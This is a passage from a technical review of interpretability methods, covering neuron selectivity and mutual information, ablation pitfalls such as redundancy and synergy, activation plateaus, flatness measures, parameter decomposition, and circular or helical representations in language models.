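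Amjad and colleagues ranked neurons by mutual information, and their results depended on whether they ranked the whole network at once or each layer separately. Their networks were trained on handwritten digits and had two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. When they ranked both layers together, removing the neurons with the least mutual information did more damage than removing neurons at random. Within each layer, however, neurons with more mutual information generally mattered more.

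The reversal is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship within each group changes direction when the groups are combined. Neurons in the second layer each carried more information about the digit, but many duplicated one another. A combined ranking put the first layer's neurons first for removal because each carried little information. Removing them made the network fail, since the second layer depended on them.

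### Why single and cumulative ablation led to different conclusions

When neurons duplicate one another, ablating just one has little effect because the others still carry the same information. Single ablation can therefore rank them below a neuron that adds only a little information of its own. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, used this redundancy to explain why selectivity looked harmful or irrelevant in single ablations but mildly beneficial in cumulative ones.

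Redundancy probably explains only part of the disagreement, because Amjad and colleagues removed neurons cumulatively both when they ranked all layers together and when they ranked neurons within each layer, and the two approaches gave opposite results. Combining layers can't be the full explanation either, because Morcos and colleagues found the negative relationship when they looked at the early layers separately. The networks also differed. Amjad and colleagues used small, fully connected networks, and their results were less clear with batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training.

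Information measures also don't measure importance when more neurons are removed at once. Amjad and colleagues used CIFAR-10 networks with four hidden layers. In the third layer, about 70 of the 250 neurons were active. Removing those 70 disabled the network, and removing the other 180 had almost no effect, so ranking neurons by the measure worked well there. In the fourth layer, they had to remove about 250 of the 500 neurons to disable the network, although 100 of those 250 were enough for full performance. You can't tell from a neuron's score whether the network needs that neuron or has a substitute for it.

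Ablation also can't show whether a network needs to learn selective neurons. Leavitt and Morcos tested this in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) by penalizing selectivity during training. Networks with less selectivity performed about as well, and sometimes better.

Ranadive and colleagues found an exception at the start of training. In ResNet-50, a larger image classifier, selectivity rose sharply in all parts of the network during the first few epochs (passes through the training data), then fell in the early and middle layers. Suppressing selectivity from the start made the final network significantly less accurate, but suppressing it from the fifth epoch onwards made little difference. In the trained network, removing selective units did less damage than removing random ones in the early and middle layers, but more damage in the last group of layers. They therefore suggest that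 many selective units in trained networks are left over from a solution that was useful early in training.

### Newer tests on heads, features and shared neurons

The studies of image classifiers used networks that are small by current standards, and most examined single neurons. In 2026, researchers ran similar tests on transformers, using other components and other measures of information.

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, studied Geneformer, a 316-million-parameter model of gene activity in single cells. Biologists hope to use its attention weights to identify which genes regulate which. Kendiukhov ranked all 324 attention heads by how well their weights matched a database of known regulatory links, then removed heads and tested predictions of which genes change when an experiment suppresses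 another gene. The score was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen gene that changed ranks above one that didn't, so 0.5 is chance.

| Heads removed | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| 5 with the most regulatory signal | 0.704 |
| 20 with the most regulatory signal | 0.703 |
| 50 with the most regulatory signal | 0.701 |
| 20 at random | 0.697 |
| 5 with the least regulatory signal | 0.706 |

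Removing the top 50 heads had no statistically significant effect, whereas removing 20 random heads caused a small but significant drop, possibly because the test hardly requires regulatory information. Ranking genes by how much their activity varies from cell to cell scored 0.881 without using the model.

Despite this result, the top-ranked heads clearly affect the model's output, since removing them changed its logits 23 times as much as removing the same number of random heads. But some of them may have had no way to affect the test score. The baseline of 0.704 equals the score that Kendiukhov reports for attention weights in layer 13, and removing every head in layer 14, or the MLPs in layers 13 to 15, left it at exactly 0.704. This would happen if the score came from layer 13's attention weights, because nothing later in the model can change them. Regulatory signal was concentrated in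 the late layers, so several top-ranked heads could also be too late in the model to change the score.

In *Dissecting Chronos*, Mishra (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on Chronos-T5-Large, a 710-million-parameter model that predicts how a series of numbers will continue. Mishra labelled a feature "seasonality" or "upward trend", for example, if its activity correlated with that pattern in artificial data. Mishra then compared three encoder layers by removing features from each and measuring the increase in forecast error.

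| Encoder layer | Features with a label | Median increase, one feature removed | Largest increase, one feature removed | Error as 64 features were removed together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.95 | 26.32 | 7.05 → 21.54 |
| 11 | 25.8% | 1.26 | 38.61 | 2.61 → 25.32 |
| 23 | 59.8% | 2.98 | 11.65 | 3.62 → 2.73 |

Mishra concludes that causal importance falls as semantic richness rises. Removing features jointly supports this for layers 11 and 23. The forecasts collapsed without 64 features from layer 11 but improved slightly without 64 from layer 23. However, three layers are too few to establish a trend, and layer 5 doesn't fit, because it has the fewest labels but a smaller maximum effect than layer 11. The median effect even increases with the share of labelled features.

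Much of the error increase in the single-feature tests probably came from replacing the layer's real activation with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, which every test did. In a larger run on layer 23, removing any one of 200 features raised the forecast error by an average of 2.37 and never by more than 2.44, and 200 different features are unlikely to have almost identical effects. As Mishra removed all 200 together, the error stayed at about 3.6. The joint removals are therefore better evidence. But Mishra chose the features by the length of their output vectors, not by their labels, so the experiment can't show whether labelled features matter less than unlabelled ones in the same layer.

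The most positive result concerns neurons that recur in separately trained models. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) correlated neuron activations between pairs of models on the same text. They matched two neurons if each was the other's closest counterpart. Matching Pythia-160M with GPT-2 produced 2,672 shared neurons out of 36,864, or about 7%. Zeroing all of these raised Pythia's perplexity sharply, and far more than zeroing equally many other neurons from the same layers.

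Shared neurons were also more selective on average, meaning their output vectors tended to favour a few tokens. But Dravid and colleagues chose these neurons by correlation between models, so the experiment isn't evidence that selectivity finds important neurons. They suggest that features which greatly reduce the training loss tend to get their own neuron in every model, while less useful features are mixed together differently in each model. If so, recurrence across models may be a better sign of importance than selectivity. The evidence so far is a single joint ablation in a small model. The control neurons matched the shared ones by layer, but not necessarily by activation size, so zeroing may have changed the shared neurons' activations more.

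A single shared neuron can also be a very good detector. Dravid and colleagues used one in Pythia-6.9B to pick out JavaScript from code in several languages. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.98, compared with 0.09 for another neuron that also responded to JavaScript. This makes the neuron useful for filtering data, but only an intervention could show whether Pythia uses it to write JavaScript.

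### Information that only a group carries

Every measure so far scores one component or a whole layer. Amjad and colleagues give an example where scoring single neurons fails completely. Two neurons are each on half the time, independently of each other, and the class is 1 if exactly one of them is on. Neither neuron alone carries any information about the class, but together they determine it. Researchers call this synergy. A simple measure of it subtracts the information that each neuron carries alone from the information that the pair carries:

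I(T₁, T₂; Y) − I(T₁; Y) − I(T₂; Y)

The result is positive if synergy outweighs redundancy, and negative if redundancy outweighs synergy.

| Two neurons | Information in each | Information in the pair | Difference | Accuracy after zeroing one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The class is 1 if exactly one is on | 0 bits | 1 bit | +1 bit | Falls from 100% to 50% |
| Both indicate the class, and either is enough | 1 bit | 1 bit | −1 bit | Stays at 100% |

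Here, mutual information identifies only the redundant neurons, and single ablation identifies only the synergistic ones. A researcher who uses both will find all four neurons.

A group can contain both synergy and redundancy, and the two partly cancel in the simple difference. Partial information decomposition separates the total into redundant information, information unique to each component, and synergy. Amjad and colleagues proposed it as the next step. They suspected synergy in the first layer of their CIFAR-10 networks, but didn't measure it directly. They suspected it because neurons there varied a lot but individually carried little information about the class, and removing them by rank worked hardly better than removing them at random.

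A synergy score for attention heads would have the same weakness as the other measures, because two heads can jointly determine a variable that no later layer uses. The interaction effect from joint patching is more direct, because it measures how the heads' effects on the model's output combine. Synergy could still help researchers choose which of the half-million pairs of heads in a 7-billion-parameter model to patch together. They would first have to check, on a sample of pairs, that high synergy predicts a large interaction effect.

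### When to use information measures as a filter

Low scores can sometimes rule components out. If a component has exactly the same activation on both prompts, patching it can't change anything, so researchers can skip it. Zero entropy doesn't justify skipping a component if researchers calculated it only from whether the activation was on or off, because a neuron can vary a great deal while staying on. A constant activation also doesn't make a component safe to remove. The massive activations in LLaMA2-7B barely vary between prompts, but the model fails without them.

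If the activations at all positions in a layer together carry no information about a variable, later layers can't recover it unless they have another route to the input. A linear probe's failure doesn't show that the information is absent. In the synergy example, no linear probe can decode the class from the two neurons, but a small nonlinear network can decode it perfectly.

High scores on these measures are most useful for choosing which components to patch first within a single layer, especially if few of the components duplicate one another. They are less reliable for comparing layers, because single neurons in later layers often carry more information about the answer even when the network depends more on earlier layers. High scores can also mislead if the variable is easy to read from many parts of the network. In that case, a researcher can remove the highest-scoring components as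 a group and check whether this does more damage than removing random groups of the same size from the same layer.

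## If small changes barely alter the output, is nothing happening there?

A component can carry information that never reaches the output, so a researcher might test sensitivity directly by changing an activation or a weight slightly and checking whether the output changes. This can make a site look unused when it isn't, because a small change only tests values near the current one. In trained networks, the output often barely changes near that value but changes sharply further away.

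### Moving an activation from one prompt to another

The clearest evidence comes from the interpolation experiments of Janiak and colleagues, who changed the residual stream at the last token, just after the first layer. They measured how far the last layer's vector had moved from its value in the unaltered run on prompt A:

d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

Here F is the rest of the model, and α takes 50 evenly spaced values from 0 (prompt A) to 1 (prompt B). They divided each distance by d(1), so every curve ends at 1.

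One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was" followed by "very" or "in". The curve was flat, jumped, and then flattened again. The difference between the logits of the two prompts' top predictions followed much the same course, so the jump is a real switch in what the model predicts. For similar prompts, such as two ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve was close to a straight line. Janiak and colleagues take this to mean that both activations lie in the same stable region. The curve alone can't confirm this, because dividing by d(1) hides whether the total change was large or small.

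On 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books, the jump in output was sharper in larger models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. It also sharpened during training. In randomly initialised models the output changed almost linearly, and the sharpening levelled off earlier in OLMo-1B than in OLMo-7B. Maps of the plane through three activations showed a smooth gradient of outputs turning into solid blocks with narrow borders, so at least part of the change comes from sharper borders and not only from additional regions.

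Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma. However, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found flat regions, which they call activation plateaus, in Gemma-2-9B. They rotated the activation towards a new direction while keeping its length constant, instead of moving it along a straight line.

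The choice of path matters because a straight line between two vectors passes through shorter vectors in the middle. If A and B are perpendicular and equally long, the direction turns twice as fast at the midpoint as at the ends, so a normalisation step that removes length would make its output change faster in the middle. That could explain some of the jump, but not all of it. Plateaus also appear when the length doesn't shrink, and a version of GPT-2 Large without normalisation layers gives almost the same curves as the ordinary model.

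### Plateaus and polytopes

An older account divides activation space much more finely. In a ReLU network, each neuron is either off (its output is zero) or on (its output is a linear function of its input). *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) groups activations that switch on exactly the same neurons into regions called polytopes. It labels each polytope with a string of ones and zeros, one digit per neuron. Crossing a border between neighbouring polytopes flips one digit, and the number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

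Inside a polytope, the network is exactly linear, so its output can change steeply, but always at the same rate. A gradient therefore predicts the effect of a patch perfectly if the patch stays inside one polytope. On a plateau, by contrast, the slope is close to zero, but the slope can change many times.

Plateaus seem to be far larger than polytopes. Janiak and colleagues saw a single jump between dissimilar prompts and expected that many neurons had switched, though they didn't count the switches. Because GPT-2 Large has a smooth activation function, researchers treated a neuron as on if its output was positive. Neurons switched moderately more often at the jump, so borders between polytopes are denser there.

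Black and colleagues found a similar but weak pattern in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Polytope borders were slightly denser between activations for images of different classes than between activations for images of the same class. The gap grew in later layers and was absent in an untrained network. But when they made an activation longer without changing its direction, the predicted class often changed in areas with few borders. Counting how many neurons switch is therefore an unreliable way to find where the output changes.

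### What keeps the output steady?

There may be nothing happening on a plateau, with the computation that determines the prediction taking place at the border, where one prediction changes to another. Alternatively, later layers may create the flatness by removing small disturbances, which keeps the prediction the same.

Plateaus are surprising in a transformer. Layers only add to the residual stream, so a change that no later layer responded to would reach the end intact, and the distance from the original output would grow in proportion to α. A plateau can only occur if later layers respond to the change somewhere along the path.

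In GPT-2 Large, the MLP layers produce most of that response. Fixing the attention outputs at their average along the path hardly changed the curves, but fixing the MLP outputs the same way removed the plateaus. The plateaus also became flatter with each additional layer between the interpolation and the measurement. The MLPs' sensitivity, measured by the magnitude of the matrix of slopes from their inputs to their outputs, was low on the plateaus and peaked at the jump. These slopes roughly multiply from layer to layer, so modest peaks in single layers can produce a sharp jump at the end.

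This shows where plateaus come from, but both explanations remain possible. Suppose the total movement at the last layer is 100 units and a small disturbance contributes 2. The curve will look flat if later layers shrank the disturbance from 10 units to 2. It will also look flat if they passed on 2 units unchanged while greatly amplifying changes near the border. Researchers would have to follow the absolute size of a disturbance through the layers to tell which happened.

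*Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) compared real activations in GPT-2 small with random vectors that had the same mean and covariance, rotating both in random directions. The model's predictions barely changed until a real activation had turned by about 40 degrees, but they began to change as soon as a random vector turned. This fits the idea that the model removes noise, because training would make it less sensitive to small changes in activations that actually occur. However, random vectors might simply lie closer to a border where the output changes, and Heimersheim and Mendel acknowledge that the difference could have a trivial explanation.

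Their theory starts from superposition, in which feature directions overlap. Each active feature slightly activates others, and the model must suppress this noise without suppressing real features. A push along one feature's direction should therefore leave the plateau at a shorter distance than a push spread over several. Heimersheim and Mendel found that pushes towards other real activations had more effect than random ones, but Heimersheim later lost confidence in that result because the choice of baseline might explain much of the difference.

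Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim designed a stricter test. They rotated an early-layer activation towards one candidate feature, towards another, and towards mixtures of the two, and recorded the angle at which the response near the end of the model crossed a threshold. They then fitted

(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1

where α₁ and α₂ are the threshold angles for the two pure directions, φ sets the mixture, and α is the mixture's threshold angle. If p is 2, mixtures cross the threshold as easily as pure directions do, once each direction's own sensitivity is taken out. If p is above 2, mixtures need a larger push.

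| Type of direction in Gemma-2-9B | Mean p |
|---|---|
| Difference between prompts that contrast one concept | 2.42 |
| Most active sparse autoencoder features | 2.28 |
| Directions optimised for a large downstream effect | 2.21 |
| Average difference between random pairs of prompts | 2.05 |
| Main directions of variation (PCA) | 2.03 |
| Random | 2.03 |

For the concept directions, p was also above 2 in five other models. The difference is consistent but small. With two equally sensitive directions, a p of 2.42 means sin α must be only 6% larger for an equal mixture than for a pure direction. The true effect may be stronger, because the candidate directions probably don't exactly match the model's real features. In a toy network with known features, p was 3–3.4 for the exact directions and fell to 2.3–2.6 when the directions were moderately misaligned.

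The results make noise removal more plausible, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim accept that plateaus could instead reflect a general robustness, or a mechanism that pulls unusual activations back towards familiar ones. Under any of these explanations, the activation still plays a role, because replacing prompt A's value with prompt B's changes the prediction, even though a small push in the same direction does almost nothing. An ablation can also miss this role if its replacement value lies on the same plateau as the original.

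### A flat start can hide almost the whole effect

The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), is nearly flat except around z = 0, where it rises from near 0 to near 1. Suppose a patch moves its input from −8 to 8. The output rises from 0.0003 to 0.9997, an effect of about 0.999. But the slope at −8 is only 0.000335. Attribution patching multiplies that slope by the input change of 16, so it would estimate an effect of about 0.005, almost 200 times too small. Testing a small change wouldn't reveal the problem either, since moving the input from −8 to −7 raises the output by only 0.0006.

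| Method | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Slope at the starting point | 0.005 |
| Slope plus second-order correction | 0.048 |
| Average slope at ten points along the path | 0.999 |
| Actually patching | 0.999 |

The second-order correction, the next term of the Taylor expansion, adds 0.043, which still leaves the estimate at about a twentieth of the true value. The correction is eight times the original estimate, though, which is a sign that the estimate is unreliable. Adding more terms wouldn't help, because the sigmoid's Taylor series at −8 converges only for changes smaller than about 8.6. For a change of 16, the estimates eventually get worse as terms are added.

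Averaging the slope along the path works because some of the points fall on the jump. A sharper jump needs more points, which is a drawback if jumps sharpen as models grow.

### Flat directions in the weights

The same question applies to a model's weights. Researchers usually study it with the Hessian again, this time using the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights. At a minimum of the loss, very small weight changes in a direction of zero curvature barely alter the loss.

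Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026), in *Flat oceans*, looked for directions that stay flat over larger distances. They trained small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and searched for changes to the weights that left the outputs on 10,000 images the same. They found three main reasons why a layer's weights could change freely:

| Reason | What happens |
|---|---|
| Unread inputs | The change affects only the response to input patterns that never reach the layer |
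| Ignored outputs | The layer's output changes, but later layers don't respond |
| Inactive units | The change affects a unit's input only on images for which the unit is off |

In the second and third hidden layers of their standard network, which had 128 ReLU units per layer, these free directions made up 16–64% of all directions once the network was accurate. Unread inputs accounted for at most 7%. Inactive units accounted for most of the freedom in the second layer. The share of free directions rose with width, from 6.7% of the second layer with 32 units per layer to 87.9% with 256 after long training. It fell with depth, from 79.9% with two hidden layers to zero with five.

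Most of the freedom didn't depend on the particular images. When Lanzillotta and Hofmann doubled the set by adding new images of digits, 94–99% of the free directions in the hidden layers remained free. In a network with 64 units per layer, changes along a typical free direction could also be about 300 times larger than changes along a random direction before the outputs moved noticeably.

A large share of free directions doesn't mean that the same share of units is unused, because each direction is a combination of many weights. A unit's output may depend completely on one combination of its inputs and not at all on another, so that half of its directions are free even though removing the unit would ruin the network's output. GELU networks had only approximately free directions, and many language models use smooth activation functions of this kind.

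Directions that are free when changed one layer at a time may alter the output when changed together. In networks trained on only 1,000 images, Lanzillotta and Hofmann counted 13,034 free directions across all layers, but changing them all at once altered the outputs. They also built sets of directions to be free jointly, which contained 6,719 directions when built from the bottom layer up and 7,999 when built from the top down. Testing one layer at a time would therefore have overstated the unused space by at least 60%.

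### Do measures of flatness track known circuits?

The local learning coefficient, written λ, summarises flatness in one number. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many settings of the weights give the same predictions. Take all the weights near the trained ones whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, their volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, so a lower λ means a flatter minimum. Four simple losses with two weights, each with its minimum at zero, show what the number captures:

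| Loss | λ | Role of the second weight |
|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | Always matters |
| w₁² | ½ | Never matters |
| w₁²w₂² | ½ | Matters only if w₁ isn't zero |
| w₁⁴ | ¼ | Never matters |

The second and third losses have the same λ, but w₂ is unused only in the second. In the third, when both weights start at zero, changing either one alone does nothing, while changing both raises the loss. So we can't conclude from a low λ that a part does nothing when its weights are changed together. In the fourth, the curvature at zero is zero in every direction, although a large enough change to w₁ would change the loss a great deal.

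Interpretability researchers have hoped that λ would change when a circuit forms during training. One test used a toy network that compresses several rarely active features into two dimensions. In a clean run, the effective rank of its weight matrix, roughly the number of dimensions it uses, jumps from about 1.81 to 2.00. Where such a jump occurred, λ was higher at the jump than at random points in the same run. But only about a quarter of 20 runs with identical settings had a clean jump. Features also emerged early in training, while the jump that λ responded to came late. Less sparse features produced no jump, yet λ drifted about three times as much as in the standard setting. The network is tiny, but these results make λ a poor detector of circuits by itself.

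Susceptibilities give more detail because they relate one component to one prediction. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, define the susceptibility of component C for a token y in context x as

χ = −Cov( φ_C , ℓ_xy − L )

where φ_C is the rise in the overall loss when only C's weights change, ℓ_xy is the loss on that token, and L is the overall loss. The covariance is over random changes to the weights, with changes that raise the loss a lot being unlikely. If the changes to C that hurt the model overall also tend to make this token less likely, χ is negative, which suggests that C helps to predict the token. A positive χ suggests that C works against it.

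Their model had 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads each. Earlier work had identified two induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed it before. In *Structural Inference*, Baker and colleagues (2025) had used susceptibilities to separate these heads from others in the same layer that handle common multi-token patterns, and the separation held in four training runs. Wang and colleagues then tracked the susceptibilities through training and saw tokens in repeated sequences split off from the rest during the stages when the induction circuit forms.

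These are successes on a known circuit, but at the end of training, a single pattern, in which all 16 heads help or oppose a token together, explained 95% of the variation in susceptibilities. Only the remaining 5% distinguishes one head from another, so the raw size of a head's susceptibility probably depends more on the token than on the head. A value near zero also doesn't prove that a component does nothing. The changes stay close to the trained weights, and φ_C leaves every other component as it is, so a dormant backup could look unused, as it does under single ablation.

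### Removing unused parts in any combination

Parameter decomposition tests unused weights more strictly. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into pieces that each read one direction from their input and write one direction to their output. About 10,000 pieces were used at all, and the model needed an average of 205 per token.

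A second network predicts each piece's importance g at each token, from 0 (unused) to 1 (necessary). The researchers then multiply the piece by

m = g + (1 − g) r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. A necessary piece always stays at full strength, while an unused one can be left in place, removed or weakened. They train the decomposition so that the model's output stays the same for every choice of r, across all pieces at once.

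Simpler tests can miss pieces that matter. Suppose pieces A and B each contribute 1:

| Arrangement | Both kept | A removed | B removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B cancel | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Either one is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If researchers only removed all the supposedly unused pieces together, the cancelling pair would seem to do nothing, and if they only removed pieces one at a time, the redundant pair would seem to do nothing. Allowing any combination of removals exposes both pairs. It also rules out a decomposition that uses a separate piece to reproduce the model's output on each training example, because those pieces would interfere with one another when several were left on.

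A part can meet even this requirement and still affect the output under some joint interventions. In the redundant pair, the decomposition can mark A as necessary and B as unused. A then always stays on, so no permitted combination shows that B would take over if A were removed.

There are far too many combinations to try them all, so Bushnaq and colleagues train on random choices of r and on adversarial ones, which an optimiser selects to do as much damage as possible. With random choices, the decomposed model's loss was 2.84, compared with 2.71 for the original. That sounds close, but the original had reached 2.84 after only 27% of its training. The adversarial results depended on how long the optimiser searched:

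| Steps of adversarial search | Divergence from the original model's predictions (KL) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

A longer search found combinations of "unused" pieces whose removal wrecked the model's predictions. Some of these failures may not reflect real computation. Suppose 10,000 unused pieces each add a tiny amount of noise, either +0.01 or −0.01 at random. Most of the noise cancels, so the total typically has a size of about 1. If an optimiser removes only the negative pieces, the total becomes about 50. The output changes drastically even though no piece plays a meaningful part in the behaviour.

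To limit this, when Bushnaq and colleagues evaluated the decomposition, they made the optimiser use the same choices for every text in a batch, so the optimiser couldn't take advantage of noise in a single example. The figures in the table already include this restriction. Bushnaq and colleagues think a better decomposition could withstand much more searching, but they don't know how much robustness a researcher should demand. They suggest basing the standard on the removals someone might realistically make when studying or editing the model.

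## Do circles, helices and other regular shapes carry the computation?

Researchers also pick sites because the activations there form a regular shape. In many language models, the activations for the twelve months lie in order around a circle, and those for numbers lie on a curve resembling a helix.

To find a representation manifold, researchers usually average the activations for each value of a variable, then look for a few directions that contain most of the differences between the averages. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* for the number of characters since the last line break in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They averaged the residual stream after an early layer for each count from 1 to 150. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which points vary most, showed that six directions held 95% of the variance among the averages.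 In those six dimensions, the averages formed a twisting curve. Averaging removes whatever doesn't depend on the count, so individual activations will look messier than the curve.

A regular shape in a model's representations can seem causal because it would make some computations easy. If month v sits at the angle 30v degrees, August is at 240 degrees. Adding six months adds 180 degrees, giving 420, which is the same angle as 60, or February. Small transformers trained only on this kind of arithmetic do use periodic representations, so *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) calls it a natural hypothesis that language models do the same.

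The hypothesis combines several claims. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, separate four of them, using the sum 23 × 17 = 391 as their example:

| Claim | What it means for the last digit of 391 |
|---|---|
| Decodability | The activations reveal that the answer ends in 1 |
| Shape | The activations for the ten possible last digits lie on a circle or another regular curve |
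| Ownership | The curve belongs to the last digit itself, and not to 3 × 7 = 21, which determines it |
| Causal use | Changing the activation in the curve's directions changes the answer |

A probe tests only the first claim.

### Counting characters to the end of a line

The line-breaking study is the best evidence that a model can compute with a curve. To predict a line break in text with a fixed line width, the model has to count the characters so far in the current line, compare the count with the width of earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits.

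Gurnee and colleagues first removed the directions that contain the curve. This raised the loss a lot when the next token was a line break and little otherwise. They then changed the apparent count in one prompt by subtracting the average activation for the true count and adding the average for a different count. Doing this within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

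These interventions show that the model uses the six dimensions, but it might do so without using the curve. The evidence that it uses the curve comes from the weights of certain attention heads. Before a head compares two positions, it multiplies their activations by its matrices. In the residual stream, the directions for a character count and for the same line width had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25. One head's matrices raised the similarity to nearly 1 and aligned each count with a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is almost full. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

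A straight line wouldn't support this. If the model stored the count i and the width k as single numbers, the head could only rescale or shift them before multiplying. For any given width, the attention score would then rise or fall steadily with the count, with no peak near the end of the line. If i and k are instead angles on a circle, with θ degrees per character, the head can rotate one of them and get a score of

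cos(θ(k − i − 5))

This peaks when 5 characters remain, whether the line is 40 or 80 characters wide. The model uses several such heads with different offsets. A single head would give similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters remaining, but the sum of the heads' outputs differs between the two cases.

The last step needs little curvature. The model's late layers represent the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, such a boundary predicted line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91.

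The shape did not lead Gurnee and colleagues to this mechanism. They started with patching and probing, but made little progress because they were probing for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. They made progress after tracing the connections between sparse features, and found the curves when they noticed that neighbouring features covered overlapping ranges of counts.

### Steering along a curve

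If a model uses a shape, moving an activation along that shape should change the output in an orderly way. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues tested this in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, with questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the activations at layer 28 for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve to the model's normal output probabilities. Then they moved the activation from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the first curve or in a straight line.

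If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the straight line from Tuesday to Friday passes within 0.22 of the centre, where no day is much closer than any other. The path along the circle goes through Wednesday and Thursday. In the experiment, steering along the curve moved probability through the days in order, while steering along a straight line made it jump between days that aren't neighbours.

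| Task | Distance from normal outputs, along the curve | Distance from normal outputs, straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, the outputs stayed about 2.8 times closer to normal when the activation followed the curve. Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, choosing a path through normal outputs and searching for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the activations they found matched the fitted curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages the match was weaker, with an R² of 0.47 for the curve and 0.24 for the line.

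They extended the method to a small video model that predicts the movement of a car on a hill. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly, while steering along the straight path produced blurred images. The images are useful evidence, but the match between activations and "behaviour" in that model is partly built in, because they calculated the probability of each position from distances between activations.

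The weekday results show that the output depends on where the activation lies on the circle, but not that the model found the answer by moving around the circle. Layer 28 is close to the end of a 32-layer model, and the activations were grouped by answer. If the last layers only compared the activation with a stored vector for each day, steering around the circle would still produce the days in order.

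### A circle that the model doesn't rotate

Feucht and colleagues found that the same model gets the answer by ordinary addition. For "six months after August", it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February.

They used distributed alignment search, which trains a small set of directions so that swapping the activation along them between two prompts changes the answer as a hypothesis predicts. At the final token, they could swap the starting month almost perfectly just before the MLP in layer 18. Just after that MLP, the success rate for swapping the month was about 80 percentage points lower, but swapping the answer now worked. So the addition seems to happen in that MLP. Yet probes couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer at that token until layers 22 to 25.

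That search covered only the five main directions of variation, so it could have missed a circle in directions with less variation. Patching between tasks is stronger evidence. When Feucht and colleagues inserted activations from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they inserted activations from a month question into an addition prompt, the model never named a month, and it gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. Month questions with sums of 9 and 21 both have the answer September, but the model gave different numbers for them. On a circle of twelve months, 9 and 21 are the same point, so a position on that circle couldn't have encoded the difference.

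The model does use other circles, which repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, as suits decimal arithmetic. Probes trained on plain addition found them, and changing an activation along them shifted the answers about months, weekdays and hours too, although the change had to be large. In layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, compute the sum, with separate groups for the different periods.

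The month circle seems to play no causal role in the addition step, while less obvious circles carry the result. The model could still use the month circle elsewhere. It has to work out that August is the eighth month, and these experiments don't show whether it uses the circle at the word "August" to do that.

### Testing all four claims in arithmetic

Kumar and colleagues tested the four claims in Llama 3.1 8B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J 6B on adding and multiplying two numbers below 100. They read activations at the equals sign before the answer, using only problems the model got right. They tested 108 concepts, including digits, carries, partial products and properties such as parity, at five layers in each model, which gave 1,620 cases. From the second stage on, they pooled these with the same cases from two altered versions of the activations, for a total of 4,860.

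A concept counted as decodable if the average activations for its values differed more than they did with shuffled labels. Of the 1,620 unaltered cases, 89% passed this test. But most pairs of concepts shared directions more than they would by chance, so a probe for one concept may well be detecting another.

The study compared six named shapes with a smooth curve that has no repeating part. Among the 1,457 cases with a fit, a "ribbon" (a helix whose radius changes with the value) did best in 1,208, and a torus (which combines two circles) did best in 230.

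**Ownership.** They had listed related concepts in advance. They removed the directions for all of these from the activations and fitted the shapes again. If g is the evidence for the shape before the removal (relative to the smooth curve) and g′ is the evidence afterwards, the concept owns the shape only if

g′ > g

Otherwise, they call the shape inherited. Of 1,330 cases with a verdict, 1,077 (81%) were inherited.

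Replacing the part of the activation in the shape's directions with its mean lowered accuracy by an average of 7.7 percentage points, compared with 12.6 points for all the probe's directions. The shape therefore accounted for about 61% of the probe's causal effect, with at most five dimensions against the probe's median of nine. This share ranged from 32% for addition in Llama to 70% for addition in GPT-J.

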